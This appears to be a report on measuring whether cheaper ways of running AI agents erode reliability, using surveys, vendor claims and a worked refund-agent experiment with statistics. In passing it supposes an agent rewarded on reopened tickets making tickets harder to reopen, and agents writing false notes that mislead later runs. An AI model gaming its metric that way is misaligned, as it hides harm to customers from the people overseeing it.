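Companies that sell routers say their products can save money without lowering quality. Shivam's *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* reports that Nvidia claims its router, NeMo Switchyard, matches the accuracy of the most advanced models at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The router can react to events during a task. A strong model might work out how to fix a bug and leave the changes to a smaller one, then take over again if the tests fail. This approach depends on having tests, and the refund agent has no similar way to detect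 that it has wrongly refused a return.

Nvidia's figure is a claim about its own product and doesn't come from a company's experience with customers. Tetrate, which sells another router, says its customers first try automatic routing with one team, and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. Varun Talwar, Tetrate's technology chief, says the company can't yet fully tell which model suits which task.

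PayPal tried a smaller, faster model for an agent that helps shoppers find products. PayPal's Ren Zhang told Marshall (2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*) that further training on the company's own examples made the small model more accurate, but internal tests showed it was still not accurate enough. These tests took place before the agent reached any customers. PayPal later decided to do less of this training, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model.

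Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small models for repeated, well-defined jobs such as matching freelancers with clients, and large ones for open-ended work. This division is sensible and may well have preserved quality, but Upwork's account doesn't include error rates from before and after the change. Such error rates are also missing for Tetrate's customers. Cost savings that preserve quality are probably common, but so far the best measurements come from experiments.

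### When companies replace staff

Some of the best-known reversals involved savings on staff. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring customer-service staff again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, then reversed them within weeks and apologised to the employees. Their union said calls to the bank had been increasing.

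These cases compare an agent with people, rather than a cheap way of running an agent with a more careful one, though they are often used as evidence that cheap AI is unreliable. Suppose a shop's employees handle 97% of refund claims correctly and its agent handles 92% correctly. Replacing the employees lowers the success rate by five percentage points without any change in the agent's reliability. If the shop then reduces the agent's reasoning effort to save money and the rate falls to 88%, only that four-point drop comes from running the agent more cheaply.

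The two kinds of saving can still affect each other. Customer-service employees are often the first to hear about an agent's mistakes, so after they leave, the company may count a smaller share of the losses the agent causes.

### Replacing the model in a working product

In October 2026, VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether they had replaced the model in a working AI product in the previous 12 months while keeping the rest of the application. According to Marshall, 47% had. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% said the change took almost no effort.

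The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55% of the companies that had switched. The other 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

VentureBeat didn't ask why companies had switched models or whether the new model cost less, so the 45% can't be read as the failure rate of cheaper models. A more expensive model can also do worse at first, because engineers write instructions and tools to suit the model they already have. Ben Kus, the technology chief of the software company Box, told Marshall that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, warns that a pricing agent with a new model could misread its old instructions and sell 10,000 items at a price nobody intended.

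The 45% also includes both companies that fixed the problem and companies that gave up on the new model. Neither group's customers necessarily got worse service for long. The survey therefore measures how often a switch causes trouble, but not how often reliability stays lower afterwards.

The percentages may also be imprecise. The August edition of the same survey had 169 qualified respondents, according to *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). If the October edition was about the same size, roughly 80 respondents had switched models and about 36 of them reported trouble. Even with a random sample, the true share of switchers who had trouble could then plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 56%.

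A comparison of token prices leaves out the cost of the engineering work needed to switch models. Suppose a company spends $20,000 a month on a model and could save 20% by switching to another. If the switch takes one engineer six weeks, at $4,000 a week, the company spends $24,000 to save $4,000 a month. It needs six months to recover the money, and by then it may want to switch again. A manager might be tempted to shorten the tests to recover the money sooner.

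Good tests can reduce the work of switching models. The software company 6sense keeps a permanent set of tests for its agents and, according to IT Brew, uses it to check new models for faults. The company also tries to limit the parts of its systems that are hard to transfer, such as instructions written around one model's quirks.

### Which companies and cases get counted

Vercel runs a service that connects software to many AI models, and its paying teams keep a new model for an average of only four weeks, according to Infobae's *Los modelos de IA ahora tienen una vida media* (2026). VentureBeat's survey, by contrast, found that fewer than half of companies had replaced a model in a year. Both results may be accurate. Vercel's service makes switching easy, and many of its customers are developers who only need to point a code editor at a different model. VentureBeat asked about products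 that customers or employees already depend on.

VentureBeat's respondents also choose whether to take part, and people who have just been through a difficult switch may be more interested in answering. The mix of respondents changes from month to month, and the August sample had an unusually large share of medium-sized companies outside the technology industry. The leading agent platform changed too, from Microsoft's in July to OpenAI's in August, and Marshall warns against treating the August figures for individual vendors as a trend. Because the mix changes, a rise in the share of troubled switches over several months wouldn't prove that switching had become riskier. To show that, VentureBeat would need to survey the same companies repeatedly.

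A survey's sponsor can influence its results too. SnapLogic, which sells software for managing AI agents, commissioned a survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Germany. *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports that 89% had "some level" of overspending on agents and that only 42% could accurately forecast their AI spending. Both findings suggest that companies need the kind of product SnapLogic sells. They may still be true, but "some level" could include going slightly over budget once.

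New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools, sponsored a survey of US technology leaders. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that the leaders rated AI-written code above their own employees' code, but said that incidents had increased once the software was in use. Most teams often released AI-written code without checking it line by line. Some engineers spent up to a third of their week repairing it, which left less time for reviews, a pattern that resembles the capability trap Repenning and Sterman describe.

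In New Relic's survey, leaders also estimated that AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical faults as peer-reviewed human code. These estimates were not counts from incident records. Teams often skipped a full check of the AI-written code, so the difference could be due to the AI, the weaker review, or both. A company therefore can't tell from this figure whether to use less AI or restore its reviews.

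Case reports are even less representative. Suppose that 1,000 companies cut the cost of their agents and 100 of them suffer a serious loss of reliability. If the press reports on 20% of the companies that were harmed and 1% of the others, it will publish 20 stories of failure and nine of success. A reader would conclude that about 70% of such cuts seriously harm reliability, but the true figure is 10%. Vendors' success stories have the opposite bias, because a company selling a router will describe the customers who were happy with it.

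Company reports and surveys both miss losses of reliability that the companies themselves didn't notice. Anthropic had many users who complained, and engineers who could test individual lines of an instruction. A small shop that lowers its refund agent's reasoning effort has neither. If the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 92%, the shop will probably notice only the lower bill, and may well describe the change in a survey as a success.

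## Measuring whether savings are eroding reliability

If a company moves all of its work to a cheaper method and the success rate later falls, it can't tell whether the method is getting worse or customers are bringing harder cases. To find out, it has to keep a random share of the work on the original, more careful method and compare the two methods' success rates every month.

Suppose a company runs the refund agent for 500 online shops, each with about 200 claims a month (all figures for this company are invented). It moves 450 randomly chosen shops to the cheap method and leaves the other 50 on the careful one. It should change nothing else that day, since even an irrelevant sentence in the instructions raised success by seven points in the spending-cap experiment.

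### What to record

For every claim, the company should record the full cost, the eventual outcome and the method, including the model version, reasoning effort, instructions and tools, so that it can date any later change. It should also record the number of claims handled because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a count of failures is not a rate. If the agent handled twice as many claims in June as in March, and failures rose from sixty to ninety, its failure rate fell.

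*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) recommends recording resources, money and risk separately, because deleting the wrong data uses few tokens but can do great harm. The record should also include failed attempts, retries and employees' time.

The log should also record what produced each answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Such runs should still count as failures, since the cause makes no difference to the customer, but labeling them will keep the company from blaming the method for an outage.

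### Checking apparent successes

The records miss failures that nobody reported, so each month the company should draw a random sample of claims from each group and have people check every sampled claim that looks like a success. In month 6, the results might be as follows.

| | Careful method | Cheap method |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures already on record | 30 | 40 |
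| Further failures that graders found | 30 | 100 |
| Success rate according to the records | 97% | 96% |
| Success rate after checking | 94% | 86% |

The two methods' failure rates differ by one percentage point in the records, but the real gap is eight points. The check also lets the company estimate what share of failures its records include, at least by number. The records included half of the careful method's failures and 29% of the cheap method's.

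Graders should not know which method handled a claim. A transcript would reveal the method by showing whether the agent opened the order record, so graders should see only the customer's request, the shop's policy, the order record and the decision. Leaving out the agent's closing message also prevents its confident tone from influencing them. If graders wrongly reject 2% of correct decisions from each method, both success rates fall by nearly the same amount and the gap between them hardly changes, but errors that favour one method distort the gap.

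### The change in the gap

| | Careful method | Cheap method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| Month 6 | 94% | 86% | 8 points |

The cheap method fell six points, but the careful method also fell one, presumably for reasons unrelated to the saving, so attributing the whole six-point fall to the saving would overstate the erosion. The estimated erosion is the change in the gap between the two methods, 8 − 3 = 5 points. The three-point gap in month 1 is roughly the one-off drop.

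Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effect of anything that lowers both success rates by the same number of points, such as a holiday rush or a fault in the order database. A model update to only one of the methods still affects the estimate, and the company needs to check its log to identify it. New products also affect the estimate if they hurt only the method that answers from memory. The company should count that loss against the saving, because the careful method would have avoided it.

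Harder claims may multiply failure rates instead of adding a fixed amount to them, so it helps to compare the ratio of the two methods' rates as well as the gap. If harder claims doubled both rates, from 5% to 10% and from 8% to 16%, the gap would grow from three points to six, but the cheap method would still fail 1.6 times as often as the careful one. In the earlier example, the careful method's failure rate rose by a fifth and the cheap method's by three quarters, so harder claims that multiplied both rates equally can't explain the whole change.

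The months in between also help show how the gap grew. A gap of 3, 3, 3, 8, 8 and 8 points over six months suggests a single event in month 4, while 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 suggests steady erosion.

Companies rarely go six months without changing a method. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experimenters from 15 online platforms and four universities. It lists this as an open problem because many long experiments keep updating one group and so measure a series of changes. The refund company could keep some of the 450 shops on their first-day settings. If those shops stayed at 92% while the others fell to 86%, the later adjustments would have caused the drop.

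### What to assign at random

Assigning each claim to a method at random, without regard to the shop, would be simpler, but the comparison assumes *no interference*, meaning that the method that handles one claim doesn't affect the outcome of another. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) includes this assumption among its basic conditions.

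This assumption fails when agents share notes. Suppose that over five months, the cheap method leaves enough false notes to make every claim that relies on them five percentage points more likely to fail.

| What the company assigns | Careful method, month 1 to 6 | Cheap method, month 1 to 6 | Measured erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, with shared notes | 95% to 90% | 92% to 87% | 0 points |
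| Whole shops, with separate notes | 95% to 95% | 92% to 87% | 5 points |

When the methods are compared on single claims, the cheap method's damage also affects the careful method, so the comparison doesn't show it. Careful runs can also bias the comparison by correcting the notes, which makes the cheap method look better than it would alone. A customer whom the cheap method wrongly refused may write again, leaving the careful method with an angrier customer and a harder case.

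The unit of assignment therefore has to be large enough that whatever one run leaves behind affects only later runs in the same unit. That unit is usually a whole project for a coding agent and a customer for a support agent, or an entire account if the support agent's notes cover all of the account's customers. Even then, the two groups may still affect each other. If the same employees correct both groups' mistakes and the cheap method starts failing more often, they have less time for the group using the careful method.

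### How many tasks

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent tasks. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the 5% level: the test will detect a real difference of the given size four times out of five, and will report a difference where none exists one time in twenty. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 tasks per group. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

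The change in the gap is calculated from four success rates, so it combines the chance errors of all four. At the rates in the example, detecting the five-point growth takes about 940 tasks for each method in each month, and detecting three-point growth would take about 2,600. With 1,000 tasks in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval around the five points runs from about 1.6 to 8.4, so the company could be fairly sure that the gap had grown but not by how much.

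Claims from the same shop resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent one. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per shop and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a shop. If ρ is 0.02, the sample size rises from 1,770 claims to about 2,440 with 20 claims from each of 122 shops, or to about 8,800 with 200 claims from each of 44 shops. With 35 shops or fewer in a group, no number of claims would be enough. Following the same shops throughout helps, because lasting differences between shops then don't affect the measured change.

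### Rerunning a fixed set of tasks

Live claims vary from month to month, so the company should also rerun a fixed set of old claims with both methods. Someone has to check the set's answer key first. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, nearly every agent's confidence looked more accurate, partly because agents that were confidently right were no longer marked wrong due to errors in the answer key.

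The company can run each old claim twice, once with empty notes and once with a copy of the agent's current notes. If the success rate falls only with the current notes, the agent has accumulated false notes. If it falls in both runs, something in the model, instructions or tools has changed. If it holds steady in both while the live gap grows, the new claims probably differ from the old ones. SlopCodeBench did not include such a comparison.

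Rerunning old tasks is no replacement for testing on more of them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate into two parts:

variance = (B + W / N) / M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs of each. B is the variance of the success probability across tasks, and W is the average variance of a single run. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks every time and the other 20% half the time, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, and five runs on each reduce it only to 2.2. Spending the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks reduces it to 1.3.

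This applies when the set represents all the claims customers might bring. If the company only wants to know whether the agent has changed on the same 100 claims, B is no longer part of the standard error, and five runs of each claim give a standard error of one point. Reruns are therefore good for tracking changes in the agent, while new live claims are better for estimating what customers experience.

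With reruns, the company can also estimate *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. In one setting in *Bank-World* (2026), agents attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. A Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model solved only 17 at least once but six all eight times. The Gemini model's pass^2 score was 24% and its pass^8 score was 0%, compared with 33% and 24% for the Opus model.

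The standard estimate of pass^k is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) therefore raises each task's observed success rate to the power k, and acknowledges that this is biased. The bias is large when there are few runs. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 60%, its pass^4 is 13%. With five runs, raising the observed rate to the fourth power gives 23% on average, while the standard estimate averages the correct 13%. A company that averages over many tasks can use the standard estimate and accept the zeros. *Bank-World* notes that the result can be read as a probability for new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the configuration is fixed. The company must therefore reset the agent's notes before every run.

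*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test to compare two months or two methods on the same tasks. The test counts only tasks whose status differs between the two. Suppose that between month 1 and month 6, the cheap method stops consistently solving 30 tasks and starts consistently solving 14 others. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

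### Losses that arrive later

Graders can tell within a day whether a refund decision was right, but not whether the customer will dispute the payment or stop buying, or whether a false note will lead to a mistake on another claim months later.

The company can use old cases to estimate how long to wait for failures to surface. If 60% of the failures that eventually surface do so within a week, 85% within 30 days and 95% within 60 days, then waiting 60 days would be reasonable for most purposes. The company should base the wait on the method whose failures take longer to surface, because a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed for longer.

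The measurement must also compare claims of the same age. If old claims from month 1 were compared with week-old claims from month 6, only 60% of the recent failures would be counted. The month-6 gap would then look like 4.8 points instead of 8, which would hide most of the erosion.

Some cases will still be open when the waiting period ends. Suppose that each sample again has 1,000 claims.

| | Right | Wrong | Still open |
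|---|---|---|---|
| Careful method | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheap method | 820 | 100 | 80 |

Leaving out the open cases gives a gap of 5.6 points, which is correct only if the open cases resemble the closed ones. If every open case in the careful group failed and every one in the cheap group succeeded, there would be no gap. If the reverse were true, the gap would be 13 points. The company can narrow this range by having graders settle a random sample of the open cases. If they find that a fifth of the open cases in the careful group and half of those in the cheap group failed, the gap is 8 points.

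Early signals can help a company learn more from such a sample. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, combine a few known final outcomes with plentiful early measurements, without assuming that the early measurements capture the cost-saving method's whole effect. They treat the unknown outcomes as missing data, and the known cases are representative because the company selects them at random. Liu, Levis and colleagues show that using information that predicts the final outcome can make the estimate more precise, but using information that predicts only which outcomes are missing can make it less precise.

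### When early signals can replace the final outcome

A company may want to decide before any final outcomes are in, using a signal such as reopened tickets. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for this. The analyst uses older data to predict the final outcome from early signals, applies the prediction to both groups in the new experiment, and takes the difference between the group averages. The result equals the true long-term effect under three conditions:

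- The experiment assigns the methods at random, or as good as at random once the analyst adjusts for known differences.
- The method affects the final outcome only through the early signals (*surrogacy*).
- The signals predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data (*comparability*).

Random assignment satisfies the first condition, but the refund agent may well violate the other two. Suppose that in old data from the careful method, 70% of reopened claims and 2% of the others were wrong. In the new experiment, customers reopen 6% of claims with the careful method and 7% with the cheap one. The index predicts failure rates of 6.1% and 6.8%, a gap of less than a percentage point. But customers often accept a confident wrong refusal, and with the cheap method nearly 10% of the claims that nobody reopens are wrong, which brings its true failure rate to 14%.

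Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements are associated with purchases, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. They advise using several signals that capture different routes to the outcome. For refunds, the company could add payment disputes, repeat messages about the same order and, most usefully, the graders' findings.

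Their test of the method used a California job-training experiment with nine years of results. Six quarters of data from one site, combined with the long-term records of three others, gave estimates close to the site's actual long-term effect. However, the three conditions can't be tested with the data the method uses, so someone has to wait for the real outcome at least once to check them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports such a check against 18-month revenue. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on the revenue itself.

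Critics mainly worry that a hidden cause may affect both the early signals and the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a cause can make the index overestimate the long-term effect even when the whole effect passes through the signals. The index can even get the direction wrong, as when a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) uses the early signals to correct for the hidden cause instead of treating them as substitutes for the final outcome.

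Experience at online platforms is more encouraging, at least for ordinary product changes. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Workshop participants agreed that effects rarely change direction. But the exceptions included changes to content quality, and switching to a cheaper agent is probably a similar change. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first refined their queries more, then gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some quality terms from its formula for ranking posts for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

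An early signal is a reasonable substitute for the final outcome if a full-length trial of a similar saving has shown that it predicts that outcome under both methods. It stops being reliable if the company starts rewarding the agent for it, since an agent can reduce reopened tickets by making them harder to reopen. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that a permanent change keeps acting after the experiment ends, which violates the surrogacy condition. Reopened tickets in the first month can reveal a one-off drop in reliability, but they can't reflect false notes the agent writes later, so erosion has to be measured over the months in which it would happen.

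### The full cost, and when to reverse a saving

To decide whether the saving is still worthwhile, the company has to estimate how much the difference in reliability costs. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $12, including the work of correcting it. Employees review 2% of the careful method's claims and 5% of the cheap method's, and each review costs $4. A severe failure, such as a large payment to the wrong person, costs $5,000 and happens once per 100,000 claims with the careful method and three times per 100,000 with the cheap one.

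| Cost per claim | Careful, month 1 | Cheap, month 1 | Careful, month 6 | Cheap, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $1.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Review | $0.08 | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.20 |
| Ordinary failures and rework | $0.60 | $0.96 | $0.72 | $1.68 |
| Severe failures | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.73 | $1.51 | $1.85 | $2.23 |

In month 1 the cheap method saves 22 cents a claim, or $19,800 across the 450 shops. By month 6 it loses 38 cents a claim, even though the agent's running cost hasn't changed.

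The figures for severe failures are the least certain in the table. If the 50 careful shops handle 10,000 claims in a month without a severe failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, which would cost $1.50 a claim. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate hard constraint. The company can do likewise by requiring approval for actions it can't undo and comparing how often each method skips an identity check, which happens often enough to measure.

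For ordinary failures, the company can calculate a break-even gap. The cheap method saves 80 cents in running costs but adds 12 cents of review and an estimated 10 cents of severe failures, which leaves 58 cents. At $12 per failure, that pays for a gap of 4.8 points. The company should write down a rule before the saving starts, while nobody has a target that depends on it:

1. Return to the careful method at once after a severe failure that it would probably have prevented, at least until somebody has found the cause.
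2. Return to it when the estimated gap exceeds 4.8 points in two successive months.

Requiring the estimated gap to exceed 4.8 points for two successive months reduces the risk of a false alarm. If the true gap stays at three points and each month's sample is equivalent to 1,000 independent claims per group, the estimate will exceed 4.8 points in about 5% of months. A company that acted on a single month would then have about a 45% chance of a false alarm within a year, compared with between 2% and 3% under the two-month rule. If the true gap is eight points, the rule will almost certainly take effect after two months. A company that considers a bad saving worse than a missed one would do better to add a safety margin, like the one that helped with routers, and act at a gap somewhat below 4.8 points.

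Checking enough claims in both groups would cost about $13,000 a month, or two thirds of what the company saves in month 1. With a correlation of 0.02 between claims from the same shop, each group needs about 1,650 claims from 50 shops to match the precision of 1,000 independent claims, and each check costs $4. A company with a tenth of the claims would save only about $2,000 a month but would need nearly as many checks to detect the same change. It would do better to check for one month in every six and rely on the fixed task set in between, or to keep the careful method where a failure is expensive.

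If the company returns the 450 shops to the careful method, the 50 careful shops are still useful for comparison. All 500 shops now use the same method, so any remaining difference between the two groups is a lasting effect of the cheap one. If the 450 shops return to 94% immediately, the loss came from the method itself. If they recover over several months, the agent had also damaged the notes and records, and the company should subtract the cost of repairing them from the savings.
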